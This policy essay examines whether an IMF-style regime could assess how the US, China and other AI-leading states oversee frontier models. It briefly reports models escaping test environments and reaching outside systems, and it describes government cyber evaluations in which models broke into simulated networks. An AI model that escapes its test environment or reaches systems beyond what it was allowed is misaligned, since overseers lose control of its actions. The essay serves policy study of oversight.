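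An assessment regime should probably attribute models to the state where the developer has its headquarters, since that government can most easily order changes, and data centers to the state where they are located. A state could then qualify as the home of developers or as the host of data centers. This will matter more if developers build more data centers abroad. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the American lead as fragile, because power supplies, permits and local opposition are slowing construction in the United States while Gulf states offer energy and capital.

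### Openly released models

A bank supervisor can close a failing bank, but no government can recall a model like GLM 5.3 once its developer has published the weights (the numbers that make the model work), because anyone with a copy can keep running it. Someone can also remove its safeguards, even in a country that no measure would select for assessment.

This weakens the case for a short list, since the harm may start anywhere, but it strengthens the case for examining the states where the original developers work. Only a few companies can afford to train such models from scratch, and the last chance to test a model properly comes before its release. The assessment would therefore have to focus on what the government requires before then. Assessing the countries where people later misuse the model would take far more work and could not undo the release.

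Open models also make dependence harder to measure. Millions of people may rely on a Chinese model that runs on servers in Brazil or on their own laptops, and this use would not show up in trade figures or a count of Chinese data centers. Download counts would be only a rough guide, because one company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers.

### Taiwan and the Netherlands

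Taiwan is not a member of the IMF, where Beijing has represented China since 1980. The arrangement for Hong Kong, in which China bears the duty, would not work for Taiwan because Beijing does not control Taiwan's officials, and they would not let Beijing answer for them. A new body could admit Taiwan as an economy, as the World Trade Organization did in 2002. China accepted that compromise, but it would probably be much harder to persuade today.

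The purpose of assessing Taiwan is also unclear. If an earthquake or a war stopped TSMC's factories, the economic damage would be severe, especially in China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption of chip supplies as the United States. But this danger differs from that of an unsafe model, and a chip shortage would if anything slow AI development. Assessors could usefully examine where Taiwan's chips go. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the last stage of production, which allows Epoch AI to trace them in customs records. Those records would help a regime draw up its list, whether or not it assessed Taiwan.

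The Netherlands raises the same question without the diplomatic complications. Dutch developers released no notable model in 2025, so the assessors would find little to examine except how the government licenses exports of ASML's machines. Those licenses matter because the Netherlands and Japan remain China's main foreign sources of critical chipmaking equipment, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. But China would see a regime that graded Dutch export controls as a way of enforcing American policy, with some justification.

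It would be better to leave both off the list and ask them for trade data, or at most give them a separate, narrow examination. Otherwise the list would have no clear limit. The 47 countries and territories in Liu and Turobov's study include Bolivia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where there would be no reason to send a team to ask about model safety.

### A list of two

Without Taiwan and the Netherlands, the strict list contains only the United States and China. Both are obvious choices even without a formula, so using one would do little to make the selection look impartial. Each government might suspect that its rival had designed the regime to inspect it, and both might resent the countries that made the rules but were exempt from them.

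The IMF had an easier start than an AI assessment regime would. Most of the 25 jurisdictions on its first list had already pledged through the FSB to undergo regular assessments, and the requirement also applied to unthreatening places such as Luxembourg. No comparable pledge seems to exist for AI. In February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse even a general declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries had signed, according to Stanford HAI.

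There is precedent for a very short list. After the financial crisis, the IMF wrote reports on how the policies of five economies (China, the euro area, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) affected everyone else. It later switched to thematic reports, according to *New Surveillance Tests* (Pazarbasioglu 2024). The largest powers evidently tolerated this scrutiny for a while, although analyzing the effects of their policies is less intrusive than questioning their supervisors.

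One advantage of listing only two states is that each can see exactly what it gets in return. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that states will want assurance that others are keeping to the same standards and not undercutting them. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect their missile sites under their 1987 treaty for much the same reason. But that treaty was a bargain between two rivals, and no index was needed to select them. If AI assessments came about that way, the IMF's method of selection would have contributed nothing.

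The natural response is to lower the threshold. The loose setting would add at least South Korea, Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom to the two already listed, even without counting suppliers of inputs. A wider list would also include a newcomer, such as a Gulf state, before it reached the frontier.

The wider list would take more staff time and add little coverage. The United States and China have about 82 percent of the computing capacity and 80 of the 95 notable models. If an AI assessment took six person-years, the IMF's limit for a mandatory financial assessment, examining two states every year would take 12 person-years a year and examining seven would take 42. People who can evaluate advanced models are scarce. The teams sent to Canada or Hong Kong might have only one notable model to ask about. A team in France would also have to deal with the European Union, which makes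 many of the relevant rules, much as the IMF has to deal with the euro area's bank supervisors.

An AI regime would also lose credibility if its organizers set the threshold at one model to make Washington and Beijing feel less singled out, because both would notice. The IMF, too, considered the length of its list when it chose its thresholds, but the countries it added in 2021 had financial sectors with real links abroad.

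Under a two-tier schedule, assessors could examine the United States and China every year and the other five states every three years. This would take about 22 person-years annually, roughly half as much as examining all seven every year. But the United States and China would then be alone in the top tier, which would revive the complaint about targeting.

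## Whether AI-leading states could be obliged and examined

Choosing which states to assess achieves little unless somebody has the right to question their officials. The IMF had that right in 2010 because its members had accepted a duty to consult when they joined. Governments have not accepted a similar duty for AI. They would also have to agree on what assessors may test and see, how often they visit, and what happens if the findings are bad.

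### The missing duty to consult

An AI body's lawyers might look for a duty in general international law, much as the IMF's lawyers found one in Article IV. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles on hazardous activities, under which the host state notifies the countries at risk and consults them about prevention. A government seems to be in roughly this position if it knows that a company on its territory is training a model able to break into foreign networks.

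The argument is defensible but gives limited support for examining AI-leading states. The draft articles cover only harm through "physical consequences", such as a chemical spill, and states have never turned them into a treaty. The duty is also owed to whichever countries are at risk, whereas Article IV requires members to consult the IMF, which is why the IMF's Board could decide what a consultation involves. No institution has that authority for AI.

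The closest existing treaty is the framework convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026. China has not signed, but Irish Tech News reported that the first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU.

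A state that signs the treaty does not take on its duties until it ratifies. The treaty takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and three of the five must come from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it does not count toward the three because it is not a member. The EU's entry in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows no effective date.

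Unlike most AI agreements, the convention puts its duties on governments. They must make sure public bodies use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and have a framework for managing risks. Each party also reports to the others within two years of joining and periodically after that, in a format the parties decide together. A regime like the IMF's could conceivably grow from this reporting duty. The parties could start with a short questionnaire, make it more detailed, and eventually ask to discuss the answers in person.

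The treaty's scope makes that unlikely to help with the most dangerous models. For private companies, a government can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and the Dutch Treaty Database records that Ukraine chose the second. The treaty doesn't cover national defense, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts most research on systems not yet available for use, so an unreleased model in a developer's own data center is largely exempt.

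The UN's two AI bodies have a wider membership and even less authority. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarize research in a yearly report, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others exchange views. The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and the panel's reports must not prescribe policy. China and the United States can attend the Dialogue, but neither has to supply data or answer questions. The panel might establish facts that governments would otherwise dispute, as the UN's climate panel has done, but it would rely mostly on published research, which contains little about how well national regulators supervise unreleased models.

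The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI) is much more specific. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

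1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The chain of oversight ends with the company's own directors. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still describes the accord as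 nonbinding.

The accord contains promises by six companies and none by the United States. It could still be useful to an assessor, because IMF teams rely heavily on material that supervisors and auditors have already produced, and candid audit reports would be a good starting point for a team assessing AI. But the accord does not require the companies to give the reports to a public regulator, so a visiting team may have no official to discuss them with.

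Governments could also begin by promising each other to let others examine their regulators, as the FSB's members did months before the IMF made assessments mandatory. This would be a sharp change of direction, because recent AI summits have moved away from such promises. The declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk contrasts with the focus on safety in the first summit's declaration in 2023.

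### What a public body can test

The technical means of examining AI systems are further along than the law that would require it. The UK AI Security Institute, a research organization inside Britain's science ministry, was founded only in 2023. It reports having studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, including their abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology.

AISI's most demanding published test is in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 1 December. It tested whether three OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network without human help. Unlike earlier AISI networks, this one had no planted weakness for the models to find. Building it took five months, with help from a security firm and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test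 in five hours* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which is good evidence that the test can distinguish between models. However, the network had no active defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit what ordinary users can do, so the results measure capability rather than the danger from the public version.

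OpenAI, an American company, let a British government agency test a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, with the safeguards off, from 10 to 13 November. For an assessment regime, how the test was arranged matters as much as its result. Running it cost little. The median successful run used about $168 of computing, so 12 runs at that price would cost about $2,000. The people who spent five months designing the test were the scarce resource.

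OpenAI gave this access voluntarily and could withdraw it. Bank supervisors could also stop sharing confidential data with the IMF, but nearly all of them share it. Chinese developers that publish their models' weights can't prevent AISI or anyone else from downloading and testing the models, but testers have to wait for the release.

A harder problem is that AISI tests models, whereas an assessment on the IMF's pattern would examine governments. Model tests could still be part of such an assessment. An assessment team might test a few models itself, then ask the national regulator what it had found on the same ones. If the team discovered a serious capability that the regulator had missed, or had known about but could not contain, the team would learn something important about the country's oversight. The IMF and the Bank of Canada compared their stress test results in much the same way.

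The European Union already has compulsory powers of access, but only over companies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover American and Chinese providers that sell in Europe, but give the Commission no right to question the American or Chinese officials who supervise them.

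### Military and commercial secrets

Military use is the most obvious reason for a government to refuse an examination. In May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Foreign examiners would not be allowed to inspect those networks.

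The usual answer is to assess only civilian AI. Nuclear inspections are a precedent, since the five recognized nuclear powers let international inspectors into only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. This works less well for AI because the same model may help a student with homework and an army with planning. Assessors could still test the civilian version and ask who approved its release, without learning how the army uses it. But they would miss any model built solely for the military, and a government could keep them out of an awkward civilian project by labeling it military.

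In the United States, secrecy now extends to civilian oversight as well. In June 2026, an executive order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The administration finished the framework in August but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). In September, a group of policy advocates wrote to Trump asking him to release it (ARI, 2026).

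IMF assessors can read a country's banking law before they arrive, and they compare it with public international principles. A team assessing American oversight of AI would first have to ask to see the rules. Even a friendly government might refuse, because a framework that an intelligence agency helped write could reveal what that agency considers dangerous.

Commercial secrets look more manageable. A developer's most valuable secret is usually the model's weights, and AISI's kind of testing requires only running the model. Fortune (2026) reports that the American framework would keep models in high-security environments during review and log all access in detail, which an international team could presumably accept too. The company's own use of a model before release is harder to examine, because an assessor would need staff records, security logs and probably interviews. Fortune notes that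 critics have called this use a blind spot.

The nationality of the assessors would also cause trouble. Governments are used to IMF teams that include people from many countries, but in June 2026 the US government placed two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. American rules generally treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a Chinese member of an assessment team might need a license to see the test. China would be at least as wary of an American assessor in Alibaba's offices.

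Assessors could write the tests and have a national institute run them, as some IMF teams have done with confidential bank records. But the host government could run the tests on a different model or with the safeguards on. Repeating the tests under supervision would catch some of this, but it would also bring back part of the access problem. Rival states would find this the hardest part of the arrangement to negotiate.

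### Judging without agreed thresholds

Bank supervisors spent decades agreeing on how to measure capital, so when a stress test leaves a bank with a capital ratio below 8 percent, everyone involved knows roughly what that means. AI has no equivalent standard. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI found that its results supported the rating, but OpenAI set the threshold itself. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Another company could set a different threshold, and no international rule determines what a government should do once a model crosses one.

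The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related complaint about an American proposal for regulating frontier AI. It argues that the proposal lists obligations, but doesn't state the prerequisites for its evaluations, comparable reports and outside audits. For example, an auditor can't certify that a risk is acceptable until someone has defined what level of risk is acceptable.

This is a strong objection to grading governments but a weaker one to examining them, because much of what an assessor needs to know requires no threshold. An assessor can ask whether the regulator can order a test before release, whether it can stop the release, and how many of its staff could understand the results. An assessor can also ask whether a company has to tell the regulator when a model gets out of a test environment, as models from three of the accord's signatories had done by September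 2026. IMF teams, too, can judge a regulator without giving it formal grades.

Without a common standard, though, a government could reject any criticism as the assessors' opinion. Shared methods would help, and a network of national AI institutes founded in 2024 has tried joint testing exercises. But the network started without China, and the Chinese government would give little weight to agreement among American allies.

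### How often to assess

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, also completed the attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI had predicted that networks without defenses would stop being a useful test of the best models, and it built harder ones. By mid-November, two models had solved the hardest of them in every completed run.

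The two networks were different, so the results don't give a rate of progress. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the change since April a "rapid advance", and the institute's chief executive wrote that he had expected the network to hold for a lot longer. The results came about seven months apart. Under the IMF's five-year schedule, a state assessed in April 2026 could wait until at least April 2031 for its next assessment, more than eight times as long.

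Preparation time is also a problem. If an AI assessment begun in April 2026 took 13 months, as Canada's financial one did, the team would report in May 2027, with a risk analysis designed around models that were out of date by November 2026. AISI found that openly released models, which lagged the frontier by 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests, had since narrowed the gap, though it cautioned that they might not match the frontier's most recent jumps. If they do, anyone could download a model with the capabilities that worried the assessors before the report is finished.

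One reply is that the assessment concerns oversight, which changes more slowly than the models. A regulator with too few staff and no power to stop a release will probably still have both problems next year. The IMF's criticism of the Swiss supervisor stayed relevant for years. An AI regime could leave tracking models to bodies like AISI and visit governments less often.

The reply is sound for a country with settled institutions, but the United States does not have them in this area. In 2026 it adopted a new executive order and put export controls on two models in June, completed a confidential testing framework in August, signed the accord in September, and set the first deadlines under it in December. Even a thorough report on American oversight finished that May would have covered almost none of this.

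A year seems the longest reasonable interval between visits to the two leading states. After the first round, a full examination could take place every two or three years, with a shorter check on changes in the other years.

Particular events could also trigger an assessment. The most likely triggers are a model that crosses an agreed capability level, a serious incident, and a major change in a country's rules. In 2026 the United States would have set off such triggers repeatedly, with Mythos Preview in April, the June controls, several disclosures of models reaching outside systems, and the Critical rating in November. A full assessment each time would be impossible, so a trigger would have to lead to something much smaller, perhaps a meeting with the regulator within 30 days.

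Triggers also give a regulator a reason not to look very hard for dangerous capabilities, if finding one would prompt a visit from foreign assessors. A fixed yearly date avoids this because the visit takes place whatever the regulator finds. Triggers are safer when they depend on facts the government does not control, such as the public release of a model or a victim's report of an attack.

### Persuasion or market access

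An IMF assessment ends with advice, which jurisdictions have a mixed record of following. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed a more forceful system, in which an international organization would certify that a jurisdiction's oversight of AI meets agreed standards. Like the IMF, it would leave individual companies to the national regulator. Participating states would ban imports of goods from uncertified jurisdictions if the supply chain involved AI, and might refuse to sell those jurisdictions the inputs for building AI.

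The US Federal Aviation Administration has worked this way since 1992. It checks whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards, and the airlines of a country that fails can't add flights to the United States. It downgraded India in January 2014, partly because the Indian regulator had too few inspectors. India hired more, and the agency restored its rating in April 2015. Switzerland did not act as quickly on the IMF's advice, and the difference is surely due in part to what Indian airlines stood to lose.

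However, it matters which side depends more on the other. India needed access to American airports much more than the United States needed Indian airlines. In AI, the states that most need examining are also the hardest for others to do without. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of countries buys $100 billion of AI services a year from a state, then bans them when that state loses its certificate. If certified suppliers could replace 80 percent of these services, the buyers would lose $20 billion worth of services and the seller would lose $100 billion in sales. If they could replace only 10 percent, the buyers would lose $90 billion worth and would probably soon lift the ban. Because 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, a ban on American services would be closer to the second case.

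*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) shifts the pressure from products to chips, proposing that a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This is easier to enforce because very few suppliers make the chips, and it would give a Gulf state that wants to build data centers a good reason to regulate them. It would put much less pressure on the United States and China, the two leaders. American companies design most of the chips, so the United States would largely be enforcing the rule against others. China already faces American export controls. The prospect of regaining access to chips could still persuade it to seek certification, but only if the United States gave up a policy it regards as a matter of national security.

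The United States recently showed that restricting market access can get a developer to act quickly. According to Fortune, the government effectively took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security, and then let them return. The Center for American Progress calls this use of export controls unprecedented. But the United States was acting on a company within its own jurisdiction, and no outside body has comparable power over the United States.

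Raising the stakes would make officials more guarded, even where it worked. Officials talk fairly openly to IMF teams because a bad report does limited damage. If a bad report could close foreign markets to a country's largest companies, its officials would bring lawyers to the meetings, and its diplomats would lobby the certifying body long before the decision. If the body could never realistically refuse a certificate to the United States or China, the certificate would be worth little to anyone else. For those two states, persuasion looks like the only option that could start soon. Certification makes more sense for the next group of countries, if the United States and China can be persuaded to support rules that bind others more tightly than themselves, and if those other countries can be persuaded to accept them.

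### What Washington and Beijing say

The US government opposes the general idea. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty" among the themes of its delegation to the New Delhi summit. Michael Kratsios, who led the delegation, recalled approvingly that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). That month, the United States also voted against appointing the UN panel's members. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that, at home, the government is keeping to self-regulation for the major developers.

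OpenAI, one of those developers, wants more from governments. It argues that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules for AI, and that the United States is well placed to help shape global governance. This falls short of inviting foreign assessors to examine American regulators, and it comes from a company that would prefer one set of rules to many.

The American position may be less absolute than it sounds. The same administration is apparently going ahead with its next stability assessment, despite its complaints about the IMF. The United States has a large vote at the IMF and decades of experience with its staff, and a new AI body would offer neither. But American officials have valued the financial assessments because other countries undergo them too, and they would find a report on how China supervises its AI developers far more useful than another on Canada's mortgage market.

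China expresses much more support for international governance, but on terms that would not obviously allow outside inspection. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 stresses national sovereignty and every country's equal right to develop AI. Its action plan of July 2025 supports the UN as the main channel and calls for systems to test and evaluate risks. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at the same time. None of these documents offers foreign assessors access to Chinese regulators or unreleased models.

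An outside team examining China would have existing security checks to review. Since 2023, Chinese companies offering generative AI to the public have had to assess the security of many of their models and then register them with the internet regulator. The checks have focused heavily on forbidden content, and the team would want to know how much they also cover cyberattacks or biological weapons.

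China's position on tying market access to certification is already fairly clear. Its 2023 initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI development and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. Beijing would very likely object on those grounds to an import ban or a chip rule designed by American allies. It would find it harder to object on the same grounds to an assessment that carried no penalties and began with the United States.
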